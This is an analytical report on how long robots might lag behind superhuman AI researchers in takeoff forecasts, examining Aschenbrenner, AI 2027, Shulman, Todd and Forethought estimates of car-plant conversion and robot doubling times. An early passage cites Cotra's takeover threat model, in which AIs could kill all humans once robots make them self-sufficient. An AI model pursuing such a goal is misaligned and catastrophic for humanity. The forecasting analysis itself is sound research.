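# Short Lags Between Superhuman AI Researchers and Capable Robots in AI Takeoff Scenarios

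## What the lag measures and how the short-lag argument runs

Forecasts of rapid AI progress often describe a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability. The early part of a takeoff happens inside computers, where AI systems write code, run experiments and train better AI systems. Factories, mines and building sites change much less until machines can do the physical work there too. The lag is the time between AI taking over AI research and the arrival of capable, mass-produced robots. Several well-known forecasts predict that it will last only months or a few years.

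If the lag is short, whoever controls the most advanced AI soon has an industrial base that needs few workers. A long lag would leave even a very capable AI dependent on human workers for years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, connects this to the risk of human extinction. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote in January 2026 that a "self-sufficient" AI population is one with enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying itself if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also end themselves.

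### Why a lag needs two named ends

A lag is the time between a stated AI milestone and a stated robot milestone. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) provides the two most useful starting points. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which does all the cognitive work of AI research better than the best humans and is cheap enough to run as many copies. The second is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Other writers start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser marker that roughly means an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do.

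The lag's endpoint can be a capability milestone (the first robots that match human dexterity across most manual tasks) or a quantity milestone (a stated production rate, such as a million robots a month).

Suppose a forecaster publishes four dates, all invented here. Superhuman AI researchers arrive in January 2030, superintelligence in January 2031, the first dexterous robot in April 2031, and production of a million such robots a month in January 2033. That single forecast contains four different lags:

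| Clock starts at | Clock stops at the first dexterous robot | Clock stops at a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researchers | 15 months | 3 years |
| Superintelligence | 3 months | 2 years |

Readers could correctly report the forecast's lag between advanced AI and robots as either three months or three years.

Real forecasts also depend on how milestones are defined. In a later 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She distinguishes three thresholds of automation: adequacy, parity and supremacy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going at all without humans, parity when losing the AIs would hurt it more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. She applies these thresholds to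 both AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. The lag between automating research and automating production could therefore be measured in nine ways, depending on which threshold is used for each.

Quantity milestones can also mislead. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. On a loose enough reading, the world passed a million robots a month some time ago, so the milestone is meaningful only if it also specifies what the robots can do. It is also easy to confuse the rate of production with the total number of robots. At a steady million a month, building 100 million robots takes more than eight years.

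### The five steps

The argument for a short lag is a chain:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. The improved AIs solve robot learning, the problem of training software to control a robot's body.
3. They design robots good enough and cheap enough to make in the millions.
4. Manufacturers convert existing factories, above all car plants, to build those robots.
5. The robots help to build more robots, and more factories.

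Research comes first because an AI researcher's job needs no body. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes that job as reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results, all on a computer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, judged in May 2026 that AI systems could already automate a major component of AI research and development. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes about half the time. Measured by how long a skilled person would need, these tasks grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. That is still well short of a superhuman AI researcher. Cotra thought in 2026 that research at a company staffed only by AI agents would probably stop within weeks.

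Fast progress in software does not by itself imply a short lag. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. People who take both seriously expect a takeoff lasting decades, because better AI requires more chip factories and building those factories requires better AI. *AI 2027* disputes the first kind of obstacle, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. A reader can accept that argument and still expect factories to take a long time to build.

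Situational Awareness argues that robot hardware is well on its way to being solved and that the hard part is now machine learning. Language models had the whole internet to learn from, but no record of robot movements exists on that scale, so developers have to make up the shortage with simulation and other synthetic data. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to work out how. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar conclusion in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This precedent is good evidence that a machine under competent control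 can do skilled work, but weaker evidence about speed and cost because, as Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

The main dispute over this step is whether today's robots are held back by their software or their hardware. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra leans towards software. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the hardware falls short too, especially the hands, which lack the dense sense of touch and fine control of force that human hands have. If Lee is right, better software would solve only part of the problem, and much more would depend on hardware design.

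Design has to produce a robot that a factory owner would buy. Lee contrasts a working human body with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Binder is more hopeful about price, because a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. He expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. The comparison with cars is little help in predicting durability, which engineers learn about largely by running machines until they break.

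The argument for converting factories also relies on robots' similarity to cars. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd notes that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, and suggests that large enough profits could now lead car factories to switch to making robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has also made this case in interviews. According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo imagines manufacturers converting all the car factories while superintelligences in a data centre direct the best existing robots in welding and building. As a stopgap, the AIs might coach unskilled people through construction tasks by phone.

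In the forecasts, an industrial explosion, or accelerating growth of physical production, begins once robots can build robots. Binder explains that a firm building a second factory today must find people to staff it, and workers can't be manufactured. Without that limit, output could go straight back into making more machines, and growth would depend on how fast the machine economy could copy itself. He puts the doubling time at about a year. Denain and Rivière mostly leave the effect of robots building robots out of their estimates because it would matter only after many capable robots were already at work.

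The first dexterous robot needs the learning and design steps, but it could appear without any car plants being converted. Conversion and self-building affect only how many robots are made. If either fails, new factories with human workers would still produce robots, but more slowly.

### The lag as a sum

For a clock that starts at superhuman AI researchers and stops at a quantity milestone, the lag has four terms:

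lag = learning + design and testing + conversion + growth to the target output

Learning is the time needed to train software with the required dexterity. Design and testing last until there is a robot that a factory can make and a customer can rely on. Conversion runs from the start of refitting to the first robots produced, and growth runs from then until production reaches the target rate. A lag measured only to the capability milestone excludes conversion and growth. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness lists nearly the same items as possible causes of delay: the machine-learning problems, testing in the physical world, and the slow increase in production before robots can build factories themselves.

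The simple sum is an upper limit, because some of the work can happen at the same time. Learning and design overlap most easily. One team can train software on existing or simulated robots while another designs the next body, though a new hand will require some retraining. A manufacturer can start conversion before the design is final by clearing a plant and ordering machine tools that take a long time to arrive, but it cannot make moulds for parts whose shape is still changing. Growth mostly has to wait for the first converted lines, although plants can convert in waves while suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière treat factories and gearbox supply as problems for industry to solve in parallel, but they still expect building capacity to take up much of the first year after a surge in demand.

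In a made-up example, learning takes six months, design and testing nine, conversion eight and growth twelve, which adds up to 35 months if the stages run one after another. If learning runs alongside design and testing, and conversion begins four months before that stage ends, the total falls to 25 months, with growth still taking twelve.

The lag starts with the first superhuman AI researcher, so work finished earlier adds nothing to it. If human engineers solved robot learning two years before that, the learning term would be zero, and the lag to the capability milestone could be negative. So a short lag may reflect slow progress in automating research as easily as fast progress in robots.

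### Doubling times

Forecasters usually express the growth term in doublings:

number of doublings = log2(target output / starting output)

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the length of the growth period, provided the doubling time stays constant.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, would require a 750-fold increase, or about 9.6 doublings. If output doubled every year, this would take about nine and a half years. If it doubled every six months, the recent trend for humanoids, it would take a little under five years, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. To reach the target in one year, output would have to double every five and a half weeks.

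The short-lag argument therefore depends heavily on converting car plants, which would add a large amount of capacity at once. If the first wave of converted plants could build 3 million robots a year, it would replace more than seven doublings of production and leave only two before the target.

*AI 2027* gives a doubling time of about a year for a whole robot economy that is cut off from the human one and has its own factories and power supply. Robot production alone can grow much faster for a while, because the existing economy already provides the steel, electricity and workers it needs.

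### The forecasts and their clocks

Todd starts counting when robots can already do many physical jobs, and suggests that production could then reach a billion a year in perhaps under five years. This excludes the time robots need to learn those jobs. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, Kokotajlo guessed about five years if human managers used wartime methods, and about one year from superintelligence if superintelligences directed the work. Todd says his own estimate is not very new to followers of the researcher Carl Shulman, who discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. *AI 2027* basically agrees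 with that paper's account of the industrial explosion, and its race ending reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence.

Other forecasts allow more time. Binder assumes AGI but no superintelligence, and expects robot output to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, with ordinary people still in charge, and consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years later. Lee, in conversation with Cotra, allows 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) is about Kokotajlo's later proposal for a deliberate slowdown, under which the economy would still roughly double every year. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, starts from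 AGI and allows a delay of at most a few years for robots.

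## Situational Awareness: a delay of a few years at most

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, from June 2024, concludes that robots might plausibly cause "a few years of delay", but no more. He wrote about robots mainly to answer the many people who expected robotics to lag so far behind the rest of AI that it would hold back any effect on the physical world, a view he had once found persuasive. His reply takes up only a few paragraphs of the chapter on superintelligence, which is mostly about AI research.

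### The dates

Aschenbrenner (2024) based the forecast in *Situational Awareness* on a trend in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He expected it to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He expected this growth to bring another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

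He gives two schedules for what follows. In the faster one, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The slower one allows for parts of the research job that resist automation:

- 2026/27: AI engineers with blind spots in other areas speed up research work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- 2027/28: AI researchers automate more than 90% of the job, and progress runs at least three times as fast.
- 2028/29: progress reaches ten times its old pace or more, and leads to superintelligence.

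The delay for robots has no such schedule, and Aschenbrenner does not say exactly when it starts or ends. Since he considers what happens if nobody solves robotics before AGI, AGI is the natural starting point. One of his causes of delay is the time before robots can build factories themselves, which suggests an endpoint. If "a few years" means two to four, the essay's dates imply the following:

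| Clock starts at | Year | Robots able to build factories |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2027 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Superintelligence, faster schedule | 2028 | 2030 to 2032 |
| Superintelligence, slower schedule | 2029 | 2031 to 2033 |

These ranges fit the rest of the chapter, where Aschenbrenner expects roughly as much technological progress in the 2030s as in the whole 20th century.

### Why AI research comes before robots

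Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics could be hard and that biology may need a lot of lab work, but argues that AI research needs neither. He writes that people may still be getting haircuts in the normal way while AI systems do the research that improves AI.

He estimates the number of automated researchers in a footnote. By 2027 he expects AI companies to have computing power equal to tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia chip, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes that output equivalent to nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

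Aschenbrenner predicts that a roughly million-fold increase in research effort would make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast, fitting a decade of improvements into a year. The speedup is so much smaller than the increase in effort mainly because experiments also need chips, and the new researchers would have no additional chips.

By the same reasoning, if a shortage of chips can turn a million times more effort into only ten times more speed, a shortage of robots and test sites could reduce the gain further for robotics. Adding researchers also doesn't make a physical trial run faster. Aschenbrenner responds that superintelligences would do as much research as possible in simulation, using "digital twins" (detailed software copies) of manufacturing processes. How much time this saves depends on how well the copies match the real machines.

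### Robotics as a machine-learning problem

Aschenbrenner thinks robots now need training data more than better hardware. Developers could start with a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text and already has some knowledge of objects and scenes. They could then train it on synthetic data, in simulation, and through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The automated researchers would work out the right combination.

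This last step is the strongest part of the argument. An AI that is better than people at inventing training methods should also be better at inventing them for robots, even if it makes less progress each month than it would in a purely digital field.

The claim that hardware is nearly solved has much less support. The passage gives no figures for the strength or sensitivity of robot hands, for battery life, or for how long a machine runs before it breaks. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about hands and durability concern this missing evidence. If Lee is right, automated researchers could still help by designing better hands and software. But someone would have to build those hands, test them until they wore out, and build them again, so more of the delay would come from physical work, where extra researchers help least.

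### Three causes of delay and no numbers

Aschenbrenner's "a few years" is a judgement about the total delay. He lists the causes as the remaining machine-learning problems, physical testing, the slow start of production, "etc.", but does not estimate how many months each would take, how far they would overlap, or how many robots it would take to build a factory. He is far more careful about AI research, for which he gives a footnoted estimate of the number of researchers and a year-by-year schedule.

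His own tenfold speed-up gives a rough test of that judgement. If human researchers would have needed another ten years to solve robot learning, research at ten times the pace would take one year, and a three-year delay would leave two for testing and early production. If they would have needed thirty years, robot learning alone would take all three. The estimate therefore relies on robot learning already being fairly close to solved, or on a speed-up well above ten. Faster research also doesn't directly speed up early production, because a factory needs machine tools and parts as well as a design.

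Aschenbrenner also expects regulation and public resistance to rapidly expanding robot factories to slow economic growth. He thinks competition could remove these barriers in some areas, such as military production. If so, robots could become common in arms factories years earlier than in the rest of the economy, and whether a forecast of "capable robots" had come true would depend on which of the two was measured.

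### From human-run factories to robot-run factories

In Aschenbrenner's account, people run factories at first, then AI systems direct the work while people supply the physical labour, and soon afterwards swarms of robots run the factories entirely.

The middle stage is important because it lets the first large batch of robots be built without waiting for other robots. An AI manager could plan production, find faults and instruct workers, much as in Kokotajlo's idea of coaching unskilled people by phone, but it would still be limited to the existing number of people and machines. Aschenbrenner does not estimate how much AI direction would increase a factory's output, and his only indication of how long the stage lasts is the word "soon".

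The final stage leads to the industrial explosion. In another footnote he argues, as Binder does, that the limited supply of workers now prevents factories from producing more factories until they cover the planet, and that robots would remove this limit.

Aschenbrenner thinks the economy could then grow by 30% a year or more, and quite possibly double several times a year. Growth of 30% a year would double the economy about every 2.6 years, while two doublings a year would quadruple it annually. A table of past growth in the chapter lists doubling times of 860 years for farming and 15 years for the industrial era. For superintelligence, which the table tentatively dates from 2030, he gives only question marks for the doubling time.

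In the chapter, industrial growth takes the form of self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert, which suggests new buildings on empty land. Converted car plants play no part in it. The "industrial mobilization" announced in the essay's opening pages is for AI itself, with trillions of dollars going into chips, data centres and power stations. The chapter therefore describes what happens once robots can build factories, but does not explain who builds the first few million robots, or where. Todd and Kokotajlo use car plants to fill that gap, so evidence against rapid conversion would weaken their argument more directly than Aschenbrenner's. But he offers no other source of early production, and new factories generally take longer to set up than existing ones take to convert.

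### What critics have said

Critics have focused on the date of AGI and paid much less attention to robots. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a series of posts that condenses the essay, repeats the claim that robotics is mostly a machine-learning problem without disputing it. The series does question the few years that Aschenbrenner allows for the parts of AI research that are hardest to automate, calling that figure "more of a gut-level guess". The criticism applies at least as well to his estimate for robots, which lacks the dated stages he gives for AI research.

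*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a longer critique published on the legal and security site Lawfare, argues that the prediction of AGI by 2027 relies on several leaps of faith, including the assumptions that language models can reason and that developers will not run out of good data. Some of its evidence is now outdated. For example, Kannegieter noted that GPT-4 got no more than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits, which is a poor guide to systems that now complete tasks lasting many hours.

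The criticisms about data have held up better, and they apply to robots even though Kannegieter directed them at language models. One is that synthetic data helps only if it resembles the real world, which is hard to check without real data. Aschenbrenner's plan for robots depends on synthetic data because recordings of robot movements are scarce. Another is that much of what experts know is unwritten. Kannegieter quotes an AI researcher and a journalist who give a master chef and the basketball player LeBron James as examples of experts who may be unable to explain what they do. Physical skills rely heavily on this kind of knowledge. Neither criticism shows that the problem will take decades, since robots can also learn by practising, but practice requires the slow physical testing that simulation was supposed to avoid.

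Kannegieter also cites a survey that implies a much longer lag, of at least 40 years rather than Aschenbrenner's few. On average, the AI researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of automating complex knowledge work such as AI research by about 2060, but did not reach 50% for all human labour until the 2100s. The survey is weak evidence about robots, though, because automating all labour is much harder than building robots that can staff a factory, and 2060 already looks very late for automating AI research. Kannegieter adds that the people who chose to answer may not be typical of the field.

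### Where the starting premise stands in late 2026

Aschenbrenner counts the delay from when AI can do an AI researcher's whole job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures the progress of the company's own coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

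These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase. The figures also provide little evidence about work that researchers keep for themselves, such as deciding which question to pursue for the next year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

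Success depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Aschenbrenner expected this sort of unevenness, but he thought coding would be among the first skills to become superhuman. The low success rate on inference code also fits poorly with his forecast because he wanted automated researchers to begin by making models run 10 or 100 times faster, which depends partly on better inference code.

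Overall, late 2026 looks most like the first stage of his slower schedule, in which AI engineers with blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times. OpenAI's survey allows a rough check. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate relies on a hypothetical question and measures team output, which may grow faster than progress when computing power is short.

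Actual costs are further from the forecast. Aschenbrenner's footnote implies that AI thinking equivalent to one human's costs about 18 cents an hour, or a little over $4 for 24 hours. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest users passed $23,000. The comparison is loose, since one person may direct many agents and list prices include a profit. Even so, a gap of several hundred times suggests that 100 tokens a minute was far too low for an AI doing research, and that there may be far fewer than 100 million automated researchers at first. A smaller workforce could do less work on robots while also improving AI.

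None of this rules out his dates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) based the title's conclusion on METR's tests of public models, and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The companies might also choose to slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI developers and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A slowdown that delayed automated AI researchers but not work on robots would shorten the lag without bringing capable robots any closer.

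## Shulman, Todd and Forethought: how fast robots could multiply

Aschenbrenner left open who would build the first few million robots. Carl Shulman, Benjamin Todd and two Forethought researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, made numerical estimates of that stage and the growth after it, using arithmetic simple enough to check by hand. *AI 2027* draws on the same reasoning.

Their estimates are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Todd followed Shulman, while Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd on how long it would take to build millions of robots and credit Damon Binder with suggesting one of their two methods.

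### Shulman: converting the car industry by weight

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman measured the lag from the point when AI systems have pushed their own software close to its limits. He expects software to improve first because a better program improves every chip already installed, whereas a new chip design takes months to produce and doesn't improve existing ones. By the time software nears its limits, he expects the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers, which he calls "wildly super intelligent", so his lag starts at something like superintelligence, well after the first superhuman AI researchers.

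Dwarkesh Patel, the host, asked whether existing robots were dexterous enough to do much physical work. Shulman replied that there were also very few of them. Manufacturers made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, some costing about $50,000 each. Carmakers produced more than 60 million cars a year and took in over $2 trillion. He said converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same weight of machinery as before. He expected hands to be the scarcest part, but thought they were expensive partly because they were made in small numbers, since nobody had the software to use them well.

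Shulman did not give the weights, but Todd later used 1,500 kg per car. At that weight, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kg, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots. That is a reasonable weight for a humanoid, but to make a billion of them, nearly all the capacity that now makes cars would have to switch to robots and make them just as efficiently.

He then estimated how fast the robots could multiply. A robot that worked around the clock as well as an excellent factory worker might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a $50,000 machine would pay for itself in months. Patel pointed out that this was only the financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would differ, mainly because of factories. A company might normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the whole industrial system has to double in one year, the factory must earn back most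 of its cost in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman expected larger scale, better technology and free AI labour to cut costs by a similar factor. He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year, and later in a few months.

Both tenfold figures are guesses, but the conclusion is less sensitive to them than it seems. Suppose that a robot produces $250,000 of value a year and that its whole $50,000 price is the cost of capital normally spread over ten years. The doubling time at which robots just pay for themselves is then:

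doubling time in years = √(2 / savings factor)

With no savings, the answer is about 17 months. Threefold savings reduce it to ten months, and tenfold savings to a little over five. The $250,000 is the weaker assumption because it reflects today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful. Shulman himself expects human manual labor to lose its value.

Shulman's most aggressive claim is that, in the period before that, people working under AI direction, together with the converted car industry, would need less than a year to build enough robots to outproduce all human physical labor. Matching a few billion workers with robots that work around the clock would take roughly a billion robots, which is a full year's output from an industry that has already converted. But he also said that American industry took several years to convert during the Second World War. He argued that superhuman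 management would speed up the conversion, but he didn't estimate by how much.

### Todd: a billion robots a year

Todd worked through the same idea in a January 2025 post. He wrote it in a personal capacity, according to the copy on the 80,000 Hours site. His timeline starts only once robots can do many physical jobs.

Todd first argues that people would want a billion robots a year. Humanoids cost about $100,000 when companies were making perhaps 10,000 a year. In solar power, each doubling of production has reduced costs by about 20%, and Todd applies the same rate to robots. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would bring the price to about $10,000. A humanoid needs about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks the price could eventually fall another tenfold to $1,000. He doubles that to $2,000 to allow for parts that control fine movement.

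The 20% rate is a middle value from a range of 5% to 40% across industries. After ten doublings, the price would be $60,000 at a 5% rate and $600 at a 40% rate.

At $10,000, a robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. At $2,000, it would cost 8 cents, and maintenance would add about the same amount. Electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve about threefold a year. He estimates that the total will eventually fall below a dollar an hour, and plausibly below 20 cents.

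A commenter on LessWrong thought Todd had underestimated repairs. A car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and the commenter estimated that maintaining it would cost more than twice its purchase price. Todd accepted that hardware costs could be twice his estimate. Even then, a robot would be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country, so the objection changes his estimate of demand little. It matters more for production, since technicians and spare parts would also have to multiply.

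To estimate supply, Todd multiplies 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kg to get 135 billion kg of machinery a year. He divides this by 80 kg per robot and assumes that half the capacity survives conversion. This gives about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion.

The important number is how many robots a plant could make in place of each car. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Once robots can do physical jobs* suggested two further reductions, because some plants would have to keep making cars and a kilogram of robot probably needs more machining than a kilogram of car. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots, and that he should have included a factor of two for the extra processing. The table applies these changes in turn.

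| Assumption | Robots per car | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman: same weight, 60 million cars | 17 | 1 billion |
| Todd: same weight, 90 million cars | 19 | 1.7 billion |
| Half the capacity survives conversion | 9.4 | 840 million |
| Half the plants also keep making cars | 9.4 | 420 million |
| Robots also need twice the processing | 4.7 | 210 million |

Even in the last row, output is more than 17 million robots a month. At 4.7 robots per car, making a million a month would take about 3% of the world's car manufacturing capacity, so the weight argument could be off by a lot and still support that target.

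Price is a stricter test than weight. The car industry's revenue of $2 trillion would buy a billion robots only if each cost $2,000, which Todd expects after a fiftyfold fall in price. It would buy 200 million at $10,000 each, and 20 million at the 2025 price of $100,000. The estimate by weight therefore assumes that robots will cost as little per kilogram as cars. The estimate of 20 million robots a year is more robust because it requires no fall in price, but it still requires the right parts.

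On Todd's newsletter, a reader argued that parts were the real problem. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, and one missing component can stop the line. Robots also need much tighter tolerances than cars, and time to calibrate every joint. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Some of that pessimism comes from imagining a robot with 240 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to a similar doubt on LessWrong, described a much cruder robot that could still replace a factory worker. It might need plugging in often, wear out within a year and take twice as long over fiddly tasks. Like Binder, he thought that humanoids use much the same kinds of parts as cars. His reply answers the point about tolerances well, but it doesn't show that suppliers could make enough of the parts that humanoids need and cars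 don't.

Todd inferred his "under five years" from the wartime conversion of car plants rather than calculating it, and asked readers who knew about manufacturing whether it was feasible. He thought the growth would take far longer without car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years if output doubled annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years. At 30% a year, a rate that many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. Todd guessed that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than history suggests. That would shorten his five years to between six months and two and a half years.

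Demand alone may not produce growth at this pace. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee points out that Waymo's driverless cars work but will still need years to replace most taxis, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

### Kokotajlo: tenfold growth a year

In a comment on the post, Kokotajlo estimated the growth rate that Todd left out. He imagined a world without superintelligence in which governments treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. After a quick look at Second World War data, he thought combat aircraft production had risen about tenfold in the first one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that robot output could grow tenfold a year "for a couple years", and go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years.

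Those two statements are inconsistent. Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years requires output to grow tenfold every year. If it instead grew tenfold for two years and then doubled annually, as his account of aircraft suggests, it would reach a million a month after between five and six years and a billion a year only after about 12. Todd noticed part of the problem and replied that wartime industry had not quite sustained tenfold growth for five years. He thought profit margins of 90% or more might give robot makers a strong incentive to expand, though wartime incentives and coordination were probably stronger.

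In Kokotajlo's scenario, a superintelligence studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the blueprints of current robots. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting existing factories. The refit takes six months, after which the factories make about a million robots a year, a hundredfold increase in half a year. If growth continued at that pace, output would pass a million robots a month after about nine months and a billion a year after 15 months. Overall, he guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

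He defended the speed by comparing SpaceX with its rival Blue Origin, which he thought moved about five times more slowly. He argued that a superintelligence should outdo Elon Musk's companies by at least as much, since it would think faster and could copy itself. Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. The comparison is good evidence that management makes a large difference to how quickly companies build things. It is less useful for estimating the maximum speed, because both companies buy machine tools and materials from an economy that neither controls, and equipment such as presses may take a year to arrive even if the plan takes only a week to write.

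Another commenter asked whether the existing 10,000 robots were a fair starting point. If they are too clumsy to help build robots, the world might need a decade to reach 10,000 good ones. Kokotajlo, who said he was no expert, thought that software was the main shortage and that somebody had probably already built a sufficiently dexterous hand, though only as a very expensive prototype. The conversion arithmetic doesn't resolve this question because it assumes that a design worth copying already exists.

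### Human workers under AI direction

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, divides the growth into three stages: people working under AI direction, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They assume plentiful AI labour at the level of top human experts, so their timeline can start earlier than Shulman's.

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch what they did, give advice as they worked and coordinate their tasks across large projects. Shulman had described much the same arrangement, in which an untrained person with a smartphone on a headset becomes the hands of an expert. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

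| Source of extra output | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People leave office work for physical work |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. They expect output to rise this much within a few years.

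*The Industrial Explosion* bases its figures for workers and firms on measured differences, but extrapolates to the top of the range by assuming that performance follows a normal distribution. One critic objected that the possible gain is larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest. Other critics thought the estimated gain was already too large, because an AI's instructions can't replace practice at manual work. In the LessWrong thread on the paper, its authors conceded that instruction alone might not bring workers up to the level of the best.

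The factor for extra workers has the least support. Shulman's estimate was even higher. He reasoned that if hand movements make up only about 10% of work, a rich country could increase its manual labour tenfold by moving people out of offices and keeping factory workers' hands busy. A commenter doubted that manual labour could even double, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many people who lost a desk job might prefer to live on benefits.

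Multiplying the factors also assumes that extra labour always has machines and materials to work with. The same commenter noted that metal and chemical plants, and most mines, already run day and night, so better-instructed workers could add little there. Without more metal, factories couldn't make ten times as many of the same goods. The commenter thought they could still raise the value of output about tenfold by using the metal for robots instead of cars. That gain is more relevant to the lag, and it means this stage would help to convert factories and run them well even if steel output never rose tenfold.

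### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

In the second stage, robots replace human workers and the factories collectively reproduce themselves. Some factories make parts, others make the machines that make parts, and together they produce everything in the system. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to control it.

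Their preferred method asks how long a factory takes to produce its own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added each year

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio, and its summary table gives the formula upside down.) The result is about 2.1 years. The authors then make several adjustments:

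- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time slightly.
- Human labour accounts for very roughly half of production costs, and the ratio ignores it. They expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this.
- Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

Together these bring the estimate to a year or less. Almost all of the reduction comes from the AI management factor, which is a judgement based on the first stage's gains for workers and firms.

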